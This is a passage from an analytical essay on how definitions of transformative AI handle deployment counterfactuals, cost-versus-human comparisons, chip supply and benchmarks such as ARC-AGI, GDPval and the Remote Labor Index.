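A definition that lets firms reorganise their workflows will usually give an earlier date for transformative AI, because a less capable system can qualify. But reorganising takes time, so this makes little difference if the definition allows only a few months for it.

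The integration clause also affects how fast progress appears. If jobs are hard to split between people and machines, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may need to be almost as capable as AI that can do all of them. The 20% milestone then comes later, leaving less time before the 100% milestone. Davidson uses this as an argument for a smaller gap between the two.

#### Feasibility can depend on earlier adoption

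Davidson's milestones can be met even if AI has had no effect on the world, but his forecast of when they will be met depends on people using AI before then. In his best-guess scenario, getting from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if only human effort and investment drive progress, and about five years once the model includes AI's contributions to software research, chip design and the wider economy.

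A forecast of when AI could do the work can therefore contain a forecast of when some firms will use it. Davidson's model assumes that these firms adopt AI without delay, and he acknowledges that lags in deploying earlier systems would push the later milestones back. He doesn't expect long lags in AI research and chip production because neither deals directly with the public, so he expects fewer regulations and less resistance from customers. If he is right, slow adoption by AI laboratories would have a large effect on the feasibility date, while slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would have a limited one.

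### One firm or every firm

The word "profitable" is also incomplete unless the definition specifies prices. Wages and the cost of renting chips barely change when one firm replaces its clerks with AI, but both can change a great deal when every firm does so at once.

Suppose a clerk costs $25 an hour and an AI that does the same work costs $20. A single firm that switches saves $5 an hour. But if every firm switches, demand for chips might raise the AI's cost to $24, and unemployed clerks might accept $18. The AI would then cost more than a clerk, and some firms would hire people again. Using AI for all of this work is profitable at the original prices but not at the new ones, and the phrase "if used wherever profitable" could refer to either set of prices.

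Economic theory suggests that this matters. Restrepo (2025) models an economy with AGI, which he defines as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In the model, wages converge in the long run to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. A person and a machine would then cost about the same, so a test of whether AI is cheaper than humans would be close to a tie even if AI had been a complete success. A cost condition that uses wages from before AI's arrival avoids this problem, although there are also several ways to calculate the cost of the AI itself.

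Davidson's estimate of the value of his 20% milestone also depends on prices. He assumes that about half of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year goes to workers. Twenty percent of that half is $10 trillion, so AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add roughly that much a year if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. This figure uses the value of the tasks before automation. Davidson notes that their share of income would fall afterwards, because things that machines do in abundance become cheap.

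### How many workers the chips could run

Each additional running copy of an AI needs more chips. Davidson therefore distinguishes AI that could readily perform a task from AI that could readily automate it. Performing a task requires only that the AI be capable of it, while automating it also requires enough computing power to run copies in place of every human who does the task.

As a simplified example, suppose an AI system can do every task that any US worker does, but the available chips can run only enough copies to do the work of 1 million people (an invented figure). The United States has about 160 million workers, so the AI could do only about 0.6% of their work.

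| Question about the example | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is there any task that the AI could not do? | No |
| Could it replace the staff of any one firm with up to 1 million workers? | Yes |
| Could it replace all 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks? | No, about 63% of them |
| Could it replace all US workers at once? | No, about 0.6% of them |

"AI can do any task" is true here. "AI can do all tasks" is also true if it means each task on its own, but it is false by a factor of 160 if it means all of them at the same time. Most definitions don't specify which meaning applies.

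With the number of chips fixed, deploying this AI would be like adding 0.6% to the workforce. If about half of income goes to labour, that would raise output by roughly 0.3%, far short of the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's growth clause. The same system could meet her definition if the clause lets firms keep building chips for as long as it is profitable, though that would take years. It could also have a much greater effect if its owners used every copy for AI research. Davidson estimates that tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI, so a million copies would greatly outnumber them.

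#### Will chips be scarce?

Davidson thinks a shortage of chips will rarely hold back automation. His best guess is that training AGI would take 10^36 basic arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and that running one copy would take 10^16 operations per second. With some further assumptions, he concludes that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time anyone trained AGI.

A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. If the training run takes 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, the chips must carry out 10^36 / 10^7 = 10^29 operations per second. After training, the same chips could run 10^29 / 10^16 = 10^13, or 10 trillion, copies.

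The copies are abundant because the calculation assumes that AGI is very hard to train, so only a world with an enormous number of chips could train it. If 10^29 operations were enough, the same calculation would give 1 million copies, the number in the invented example. Davidson warns that if training took fewer than 10^28 operations, there might be too few copies to speed up AI research significantly. So the earlier and more easily AGI arrives, the more likely it is that the "any task" and "all tasks at once" milestones will have different dates. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, seems to have made a related argument. According to one reply, it held that if very good software arrived within four years, AI labour would be small compared with all human labour.

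An initial shortage of chips may not last long. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, the 160-fold shortage in the example would disappear in about 2.2 years, and the capacity to run AI would grow 10 billion-fold in a decade.

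Genewein and colleagues call the tenfold figure conservative, so the shortage might end sooner. But they point out that more advanced AI might need much more computing power per copy, and that much of the new capacity might go to AI research and other uses. Each growth rate is also uncertain, and the errors multiply. Still, if the trend holds even roughly, a chip shortage could separate the two dates by a few years but probably not by decades.

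#### What deployment would do to output

The number of copies also determines how much deployment would raise output. Davidson gives a simplified calculation for an economy in which AI automates a share x of all tasks:

smallest increase in output = 1 / (1 − x)

largest increase in output = 1 / (1 − x)³

Output rises least if AI only matches human output per task and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. It rises most if the number of copies is unlimited, and the exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's best guess about how severely the remaining human tasks would limit output. If AI automates half of all tasks, output rises to between 2 and 8 times its former level. If it automates three quarters, the range is 4 to 64. A clause that doesn't specify the number of copies is consistent with any increase in these ranges.

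Even the smaller figure depends on displaced workers finding other work. If half of all workers stopped working and AI produced exactly what they used to produce, output would not rise. Davidson's model assumes that people move to new tasks without delay, which he lists as a limitation.

Factories and equipment also matter, because neither people nor AI can do some of the tasks that machines do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional machinery would multiply world output by about six. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 20% a year, which would reach Cotra's threshold, but growth would then stop. If firms could also build more machinery, the extra output could pay for more machines and more AI, which would produce still more output. Whether deployed AI causes a single large jump in output or lasting acceleration can therefore depend on whether "if deployed"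 allows for new factories.

### Comparison with an imagined world

The FTX Future Fund used a counterfactual differently. In 2022 Nick Beckstead announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that would change the fund's views on AI, including its 20% probability that AGI would be developed by 2043.

Beckstead describes an imaginary world in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour. In this world, for any human who can do any job, there is a program that can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. Some companies consist entirely of AI managers and AI workers. Beckstead counts AGI as developed if AI systems "power a comparably profound transformation" to the one that would occur in that world.

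The imaginary world only sets the size of the transformation, so real AI does not have to be able to do every job or cost $25 an hour. But the verb "power" suggests that a transformation must actually take place, so this definition is closer to an adoption definition than Cotra's, even though both use a counterfactual.

The announcement left contestants to decide how large the transformation would be. This has the odd result that a contestant might predict an earlier date for AGI because she is more sceptical about what AI can do for the economy. If she thinks fully substitutable AI would raise growth only to 5% a year, she needs to see a much smaller change before AGI counts as developed than a contestant who thinks it would raise growth to 30%.

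Open Philanthropy used a different definition for its own, smaller contest, which had a deadline in May 2023. It described AGI as AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Under this definition, no transformation has to occur, and the system does not need to know how to do the work yet, as long as somebody could train it. But the definition does not specify how quick or affordable the training must be, so readers might disagree about whether a system that took three months and $1 million to learn bookkeeping would count.

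| Definition | How the imagined use works | Time allowed | Price | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Everywhere it would be profitable | Not stated | Low enough to be profitable | Not stated |
| Davidson, "readily perform" | Organisations make it a priority | One year | Low enough to be profitable | Not counted |
| Davidson, "readily automate" | Organisations make it a priority | One year | Low enough to be profitable | Enough to replace everyone doing the tasks |
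| Future Fund, 2022 | AI can substitute for every worker | Not stated | $25 an hour or less | Not stated |
| Open Philanthropy contest | Training for nearly all valuable tasks | "Quickly" | Roughly human cost or less | Not stated |

None of these definitions specifies whether current law applies.

### Work that people want a human to do

Some work is valuable partly because a person does it, and some, such as jury service, is open only to people. A threshold of "every task" or "every occupation" might therefore never be met, however capable AI becomes, without an instruction like the one from AI Impacts to ignore the advantages of being human.

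Other definitions deal with this problem by allowing some jobs to remain with people. Beckstead writes that a large enough transformation would count even if AI could not substitute for people in all jobs, and he gives emotional support as an example. The Open Philanthropy contest requires "nearly all" valuable tasks. In a growth definition such as Cotra's, jobs that only people can do matter only if they hold back growth. Restrepo's model suggests that many might not. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. In his model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

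It can be hard to tell which jobs belong in this category. A juror must be human by law, so the advantage has nothing to do with skill. A patient may prefer a human nurse because she wants human company, or because the nurse notices things that a machine misses. Forecasters told to ignore the advantages of being human would set aside the first reason but not the second. Patients may not know which reason is theirs, so two forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether AI can do the nurse's job.

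### Taking the people away

Other definitions are based on removing people instead of adding AI. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, defines an "automated coder" roughly as an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project and, working alone, be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. Growiec and colleagues apply a similar test to the whole economy, asking whether cognitive work would continue if the human contribution fell to zero.

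If a company's coders are removed, its researchers still choose which experiments to run, its managers still set priorities, and it keeps its chips. Wages, laws and other firms also stay the same, which makes this counterfactual much easier to specify than one about AI deployed across the world. If the definition removed the researchers too, the AI would have to decide what was worth trying, which is a harder test and would presumably be met later.

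A removal test also needs a standard of comparison. Suppose a company's staff could complete 100 units of research a year without AI, the AI could complete 120 without the staff, and together they complete 300.

| What must be true after the staff leave | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| Research continues at some speed | Yes |
| Research is at least as fast as the staff would be without AI | Yes, 120 against 100 |
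| Research is as fast as it was before they left | No, 120 against 300 |

The AI in this example is slightly better than the staff, yet dismissing them would cut the company's output by 60%. The headline "AI can replace the researchers" would fit the second row, but a sensible manager would not act on it. The strictest standard, that the staff contribute nothing, could take much longer to reach, because people remain useful as long as they can do something better than the AI or free it for other work.

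If the AI copies that replace the staff run on chips that the company previously used for experiments, research may slow down even when the copies are as good as the people. The definition should therefore specify what share of its chips the company can use to run the copies.

The length of the absence matters too. Software might run for a month without its programmers because they left it in good order, and then break in ways that the AI cannot repair. A company could partly test this by giving a team several months' leave and letting AI do its work. Few counterfactual clauses can be tested this directly, and nobody can run a similar trial for "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". Even a successful trial would cover only one team, whose absence would have no visible effect on wages, chip prices or the law.

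## How is "as cheap as a human" judged?

When a feasibility definition includes a cost condition, somebody has to decide what the human costs, what the machine costs and which year's prices to use. Each decision can change the date at which automation counts as feasible.

### Four wordings

The AI Impacts surveys, as Grace and colleagues report them, require machines that do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that drafted contracts slightly worse than a lawyer for a hundredth of the fee would not qualify, and neither would one that drafted them better for 1% more. Karnofsky's condition, "costs in the same range as what it would cost to employ humans", is looser. It also covers more than wages, because employing someone involves payroll taxes, benefits and office space.

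Open Philanthropy's contest wording, "roughly human cost or less", is close to Karnofsky's. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) call AGI a "notoriously thorny" concept to define and say that their real interest is the threat to humanity's survival, so they probably did not intend contestants to argue over a few dollars. But contestants need a specific cost threshold to calculate a probability.

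*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to the contest, replaced the phrase with $25 an hour. Beckstead's imaginary world uses the same figure, but here it is the most that real AI may cost.

Whether a machine is judged as cheap as a human can depend on whether its cost is compared with a fixed dollar limit or with human wages. The wages and AI costs in this table are invented.

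| Worker's cost per hour | AI's cost per hour | "More cheaply" | "Same range" | "Roughly human cost or less" | $25 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker, $30 | $33 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Farm worker, $2 | $20 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lawyer, $200 | $60 | Yes | Yes, if cheaper counts | Yes | No |

The farm worker's machine meets the ceiling even though the employer has no reason to buy it, while the lawyer's machine does not meet it even though it would save the employer 70%. A definition covering "nearly all" tasks in the world includes the work of all three, so the choice of rule affects which jobs qualify last and therefore when the definition is met. The last jobs will often be badly paid ones if the machine's cost is compared with wages, and will be those that need the most computing if there is a ceiling.

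### What $25 an hour has to cover

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count the cost of running the AI, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the training cost. They set the limit at $25 an hour, above what 90% of the world's workers earn, because they did not want to win the argument on a technicality about price. They also expected twenty years of economic growth to make that wage more common.

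They also read the contest's wording as requiring that the systems exist and operate at scale by 2043, although it asks only what AI "can" be trained to do. Because the contest is concerned with existential risk, they argue that a price condition makes sense only if the danger comes from AI doing ordinary work in bulk, which requires deployment. The price of an AI that designed a catastrophic weapon would hardly matter, since it would need to do so only once. This reading is coherent, but it turns a feasibility definition into something close to an adoption definition.

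On their reading, an AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not qualify if it needed outsized computing resources. Robots that could do most manual work would not qualify either if they cost more than low-paid workers. A clear trend showing that both would eventually become cheap would also not be enough.

Because the price ceiling is fixed, they could estimate the chance of meeting it from physics and engineering. They judged 2023 hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a human brain, and expected it to improve by at most about 100 times in 15 years. An AI that needed as much computation as they estimated for the brain would therefore still cost about 1,000 times too much, so only an AI that needed far less could meet the price. They put the chance of this at 16%, the lowest of their ten steps.

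On this reasoning, the exact price ceiling affects the probability less than one might expect, but it affects the date quite a lot. They think it 80% likely that AGI will need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than the brain. Lowering the ceiling from $25 to $2.50 shifts the target by a factor of 10, which is small compared with a range that spans a factor of 100 million. But if hardware improves 100-fold in 15 years, and nothing else makes AI cheaper, a 10-fold improvement takes seven and a half years.

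### Two thresholds for each task

A standard way for economists to combine ability and price is to treat production as a list of tasks and ask, for each one, whether a firm would use a person or a machine. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) traces this approach back at least to A. D. Roy in the 1950s, with an important contribution from Joseph Zeira in 1998. In Zeira's model, economic growth comes from replacing workers with machines. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) develops a model that includes Zeira's as a special case.

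Their model arranges tasks in order, so that people become more productive relative to machines as the task number i rises. A worker earns a wage W and produces γ(i) units of task i per hour, so one unit costs W/γ(i). A machine costs R per unit in every task it can do. (Both methods also use some materials, which do not affect the comparison.) Two thresholds then matter:

- I is the technical threshold. Machines can do every task up to I and none beyond it.
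- Ĩ is the cost threshold, the task at which a person and a machine cost the same, so that γ(Ĩ) = W/R. Below it the machine is cheaper.

Firms automate every task up to whichever threshold is lower:

I* = min{I, Ĩ}

Suppose there are ten tasks, the wage is $40 an hour, and a worker produces half a unit of task 1 per hour, one unit of task 2, one and a half units of task 3, and so on. One unit of task 1 then costs $80 when a person does it, and one unit of task 8 costs $10. If a machine costs $10 per unit, the cost threshold is task 8, where people and machines cost the same. If machines can technically do only tasks 1 to 6, firms automate those six, and only better technology would let them automate more.

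Now suppose the machine costs $20 per unit. The cost threshold falls to task 4, so firms automate four tasks and leave tasks 5 and 6 to people, although machines can do them. If a breakthrough lets machines do tasks 7, 8 and 9 at the same $20, firms still automate only four. The automatable share would rise from 60% to 90% if judged by test results, but would stay at 40% under a cost condition.

The two thresholds are partly linked, because better AI can raise both. As *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* notes, automation can come from cheaper machines or from better ones, and a machine that works twice as fast for the same rent costs half as much per unit of output.

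Firms in this model switch as soon as the machine is cheaper, so a feasibility definition with a cost condition and an adoption definition would give the same date. If we use the model to interpret the real economy, firms that do not adopt AI that seems cheaper are either slow to switch or facing a cost that the estimate left out.

### What goes on the bill

The costs that people leave out are often larger than the ones they include. Suppose a person needs two hours to prepare a report and costs $40 an hour, so the report costs $80. An AI attempt costs $5 in computing. A person checks each attempt in a quarter of an hour, which costs $10. The AI succeeds 70% of the time, and a person redoes the failures from the beginning. The average cost of a report is then:

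5 + 10 + 0.3 × 80 = $39

This is less than half the human cost, but the checker may miss some errors. If the share of reports with uncaught mistakes is one percentage point higher for the AI than for the human, and each such report costs the firm $5,000, that adds an average of $50 per report and brings the total to $89.

| Costs included | AI's cost per report | Cheaper than $80? |
|---|---|---|
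| Computing | $5 | Yes |
| Computing and checking | $15 | Yes |
| Computing, checking and redoing failures | $39 | Yes |
| All of these and undetected errors | $89 | No |

The phrase "more cheaply than human workers" does not specify which row to use. A developer who counts only the price of computing can say that the AI is sixteen times cheaper than a person, while a firm that also pays for the AI's mistakes finds it 11% more expensive. Liability law determines who pays for the mistakes, so the firm's bill may be anywhere from $39 to $89.

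A success rate above about 81% would bring the total in the last row below $80, even with the undetected errors. Better checking that cut the excess error rate from 1% to 0.8% would bring it to $79. Cheaper computing would not be enough, because the total would still be $84 if the AI ran for free.

The firm could also let the AI try again after a failure and call in a person only after two failures. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the cost before counting undetected errors falls from $39 to $26.70. That assumption is optimistic, since a system that fails at a report once will often fail again for the same reason.

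Even the $80 cost of the human report is uncertain. Suppose the $40 is only the wage, and the worker costs the firm $50 an hour once payroll taxes and benefits are included. The human report now costs $100. The cost of using the AI also rises, because people still do the checking and the repairs, but only to $97.50. The same AI is now cheaper than the human on the fullest list of costs.

All these totals describe a firm in which people and AI work together. The AI Impacts definitions require "unaided" machines, and an AI that hands 30% of its work back to a person isn't unaided. On a strict reading, the $39 doesn't count toward meeting those definitions, however much a firm might save.

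### When setting up the system costs more than it saves

The example also leaves out the one-time cost of connecting the system to the firm's records, adapting it to the firm's documents and training staff. If this were $200,000 and the AI saved $41 per report, the firm would have to produce nearly 4,900 reports with it to recover that cost.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, measured how much such costs matter in computer vision, software that interprets images. They chose it because researchers had better cost models for it than for other kinds of AI. They found 420 tasks in O*NET in which a worker looks at something and judges it, such as inspecting products for damage or reading medical scans. For each task in each firm, they counted AI as having the advantage only if it could do the task and would cost less to build and run than the workers cost.

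They calculated the cost of AI by adding up the engineering work to install and maintain the system, the data and computing needed to reach the required accuracy, and the computing needed to run it. They surveyed people who knew each job to find out how accurate the system had to be, which matters because the cost rises steeply as the required accuracy approaches perfection. They spread the cost over five years and assumed that computing would become 22% cheaper each year.

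Svanberg and colleagues use a bakery to show why a capable system can still be a bad purchase. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's work. In a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, that work costs about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system would cost. If such a system cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), a firm would need about 35 bakers to break even. They call this break-even point the minimum viable scale.

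*Beyond AI Exposure* found that US businesses would choose to automate only 23% of vision tasks, measured by the wages paid for them. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* reports that 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, and attributes the difference to the cost of adapting AI to each business. In the terms of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, cost rather than technology limited how much firms would automate.

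The study's measurements are now mostly of historical interest. They cover systems that each firm adapts to a single task, and general-purpose models that can interpret images without that work may avoid much of the initial expense. Svanberg and colleagues thought automation would go faster if costs fell quickly or if a supplier sold one system to many firms. In the invented bakery example, a supplier that charged seven small bakeries a seventh of the cost each would also break even. So the date when AI becomes "as cheap as a baker" depends on whether the phrase refers to a single bakery or the whole industry, and none of the four wordings specifies which.

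Svanberg and colleagues compared the cost of human workers only with the cost of AI that does the work equally well. They reasoned that a firm would not replace a worker with a system bad enough to get a worker fired, and that systems much better than a person would usually become worth building later because accuracy is so expensive. This simplifies the comparison to one of cost, but it leaves out firms that would accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

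It also leaves out partial automation, which *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) covers. The paper estimates the complexity of each vision task from the number of separate judgements it contains and the number of possible answers to each. A system that helped a zoologist classify animals might make a single judgement with 500 possible answers. The paper then counts only the share of a worker's time spent looking, because many of these tasks also include work that doesn't involve vision. If looking took up 40% of a task that cost a firm $10,000 a year, a vision system could save at most $4,000 a year, and it would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile.

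### Prices that move when AI arrives

Wages can fall once many firms replace people, as with the clerks who accepted $18 an hour. In the report example, with every cost included, AI is cheaper only if the worker costs more than about $48 an hour. A fall from $55 to $45 would therefore make AI the more expensive option again.

Chen uses "wage compression" for cases where an employer keeps its staff but pays them less because it could use AI instead. The employer then gets much of the benefit of cheap AI without using it, and that benefit would not appear in adoption statistics.

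In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, when the technical threshold is below the cost threshold, each newly automated task also increases demand for machines and so raises their rental price. Automation can raise or lower wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks, but it also crowds them into fewer tasks. Wages fall if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, because the productivity gain is then small. Lower wages and higher rental prices both lower the cost threshold, which can slow further automation.

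Over a longer period, however, the model predicts that investors respond to high rents by building more machines until rents return to their earlier level, and productivity gains go to workers as higher wages. The cost threshold then rises again. If machines are cheap enough relative to workers in the long run, firms end up automating every task. A forecaster who applies the cost condition at current prices should therefore say whether she means prices during the rush to buy machines or prices after supply has caught up.

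Scarce chips complicate the comparison further, because people may keep a task that AI could do more cheaply if the chips are worth more in another use. Suppose an AI company can use the same chips for an hour either to write a report that a person would charge $80 for or to run drug research worth $500. Either use costs $5 in electricity and equipment. If the company has only enough chips for one, it will choose the research, and a person will write the report, even though the AI could do it for a sixteenth of the cost. Economists call this comparative advantage.

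Whether the AI counts as cheaper than the writer depends on which cost one uses. On the company's books, the hour costs $5. On an open market, researchers would bid up the rent on the chips towards $500, and the AI's report would cost more than a person's. Both figures are correct, and a resolution rule that mentions only "cost" permits either.

According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, a wage can be higher than the value of what the worker would otherwise produce, for example because of frictions in the labour market. Suppose a worker earns $25 an hour but would produce only $15 an hour of value elsewhere, and AI can do the job for $20 an hour. The firm saves money by switching, but the economy uses $20 of resources to free up labour worth $15. AI is therefore cheaper than a human for the employer but more expensive for society. Definitions that aim to predict what firms will do need to compare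 the cost of AI with the wage.

Fixing the prices in advance avoids these shifts. Karnofsky's basket of jobs dates from 2016, but he didn't say whether the cost of employing humans should also be that of 2016. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stated their ceiling in 2023 money, so later changes in wages don't affect it. However, a fixed price may eventually be far from what employers pay.

### How fast the price of AI is falling

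AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and score, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were recent, so they may not last.

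The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price of each token. A model that reasons at length before answering may use a hundred times as many tokens as one that answers at once, so even if each token costs a tenth as much, the answer costs ten times as much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running a whole test. They found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, much more slowly than Epoch AI's median. They also found that the newest and best models have become more expensive to run, because they are larger and reason for longer.

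When a question asks when AI will do a task, the cost trend that matters depends on whether the best models can already do it. If they can, the relevant trend is the falling cost of reaching a fixed score. If no model can do the task yet, the first system to do it will probably be expensive, and the cost condition will be met later.

In the report example, even the faster trend has a limited effect. A tenfold fall in the price of computing cuts the computing cost from $5 to 50 cents and the total from $89 to $84.50. Token prices matter most for work that needs a lot of computing and little checking.

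### A real ruling on cost

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation had to apply a cost limit to a real result. It runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test whether the solver can work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Its public leaderboard limited the cost of a run to $10,000.

OpenAI submitted an early version of its model o3 in two configurations. The cheaper one scored 75.7% at an estimated cost of about $20 a puzzle, and the other scored 87.5% using 172 times as much computing. François Chollet, who created the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the cheaper run was within the limit and took first place, while the other run exceeded the limit. He added that one could pay a person about $5 a puzzle, so even the cheaper configuration cost about four times as much as a human.

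The $20 per puzzle was an estimate, since OpenAI was not yet selling the model. In 2025 the foundation revised it to about $200, based on the price of another expensive OpenAI model. At that price, the 100 puzzles behind the 75.7% score would have cost $20,000, twice the limit, so the run would not have qualified even with the same score.

By 2026, ARC Prize had verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same test at $0.52 a puzzle, about a tenth of Chollet's figure for a person. AI had solved three quarters of these puzzles by December 2024, and requiring it to do so for less than a person costs would have delayed that milestone by less than two years.

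A cost condition is easy to apply to the puzzles because each has one correct answer that a computer can check for almost nothing, a wrong answer harms nobody, and no firm has to rebuild its systems to use the result. Computing, the top row of the table for the $80 report, is therefore nearly the whole cost. For most paid work, the costs in the other rows matter too, and there is no reason to expect them to fall as fast as the price of computing.

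## Who decides that AI could do the work?

A computer could check o3's solutions to Chollet's puzzles against an answer key, but somebody has to judge from the evidence whether AI could do paid work such as preparing a tax return or an architect's drawing. The conclusion depends heavily on who judges. In autumn 2025, one group of evaluators found that the best AI matched human professionals on nearly half of their tasks, while another found that it could complete 2.5% of freelance projects.

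### Lists of tests

Metaculus avoids judging whether AI could do the work by listing tests instead. In each of its two long-running questions on general AI, it asks when a single system will pass four tests.

To count as the first "weakly general" system, an AI must converse well enough to win the silver prize in the Loebner contest for chatbots, be 90% accurate at interpreting sentences that require common sense, beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The question on the first "general" system is harder. The AI must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of academic subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming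 problems.

Tetlock's clairvoyant would have little trouble telling whether AI had passed the tests on either list. But none of the tests is a job, and neither list includes cost. AI might pass narrow tests like these long before it could do most work, as Sarma and colleagues warn, but it could also do a great deal of work without passing them. The harder question would stay open even if AI did the work of every bookkeeping clerk in the country, as long as it could not assemble a model car.

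Both questions ask when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the answer also depends on when somebody runs the tests. AI companies have little commercial reason to enter their models in a chatbot contest or teach them an old video game. A system may therefore be able to pass well before anyone tests it.

### Finished work, compared with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is much closer to paid work. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied the documents needed to do them. Other members of the same profession compared the AI's work with a human's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

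Because ties count in the AI's favour, a score above 50% does not mean judges prefer its work. A model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 45% would score 55%.

GDPval also covers only 44 occupations, which *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) puts at less than 5% of those in the United States. OpenAI chose them from the nine largest sectors, favouring knowledge work with a high total wage bill. Wan and colleagues estimate that producing the tasks cost more than $500,000, so extending the method to every occupation would be expensive.

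The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural designs, video games and data analyses. AI agents received each client's brief and files, and evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

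Models have improved a great deal since autumn 2025, so neither the 47.6% nor the 2.5% shows what AI can do now. The difference between them is more informative, because the two tests appeared within weeks of each other, when much the same generation of models was available.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. Many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, which language models handle less well than documents. The projects also took freelancers about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for a GDPval task, so there were more chances for error.

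Judges and clients also apply different standards. A GDPval judge can prefer a flawed report because the human's report has worse flaws, but a client who ordered an animation can't use one that stops halfway, even if the first half is good. The tasks differ as well, because professionals who write tasks for a benchmark tend to choose ones that fit neatly into a prompt, while clients order whatever they need.

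GDPval is the better guide to whether AI could do "office work", and the Remote Labor Index to whether it could do "any job that people do remotely". Both leave out much of what an employee does between deliverables, such as asking a client to clarify a request.

### Ratings by experienced workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), from MIT's FutureTech group, covered far more tasks by asking a simpler question about each. The researchers took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, collected up to two examples of each, and gave every example to five language models from a set of 41. People with experience of the job then made over 60,000 evaluations of the answers.

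Each evaluator scored an answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. A score of 7 or more means the manager could use it without edits.

| Standard | Score required | Share of answers that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7 or more | 60% |
| As good as an average worker | 8 or more | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker | 9 | 27% |

These figures combine old and new models. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models of each period met the minimal standard roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and above 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025.

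A definition such as HLMI, which requires machines to do the work "better" than people, corresponds to the last row of the table. The choice of row can shift the feasibility date by years. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate at the minimal standard halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the failure rate at the highest standard fell at the same pace, it would take a little over two years to drop from 73% to 40%, the rate at the minimal standard.

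A success rate of 70% could mean two things. AI might succeed every time at 70% of tasks and fail at the rest, in which case a firm could hand over those tasks to AI today. Or it might succeed at every task seven times out of ten, in which case somebody would have to check all the work. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but two examples of a task are too few to tell where.

The ratings also cover only tasks that suit a language model. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4, to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the worker's time, and most of the tasks they kept only partly involve text. As a result, jobs in installation, maintenance and repair have the highest success rate, 69.0%, and legal jobs have the lowest, 49.8%. The 69.0% covers the paperwork of a repair job but not the repair, so it doesn't mean that mechanics are easier to replace than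 lawyers.

Finally, the manager was imaginary, and nobody filed the tax form or signed the contract. Work with an error that would have come to light six months later could therefore still have received a 7. Evaluators can recognise bad work in their own field, but they can't see all the consequences of work that looks good.

### Language models as judges

Human evaluators are impractical for judging whether each task could be automated in each country. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) uses a language model to rate 18,797 tasks in 124 economies, or about 2.3 million combinations. At one minute each, the ratings would take one person about 19 working years.

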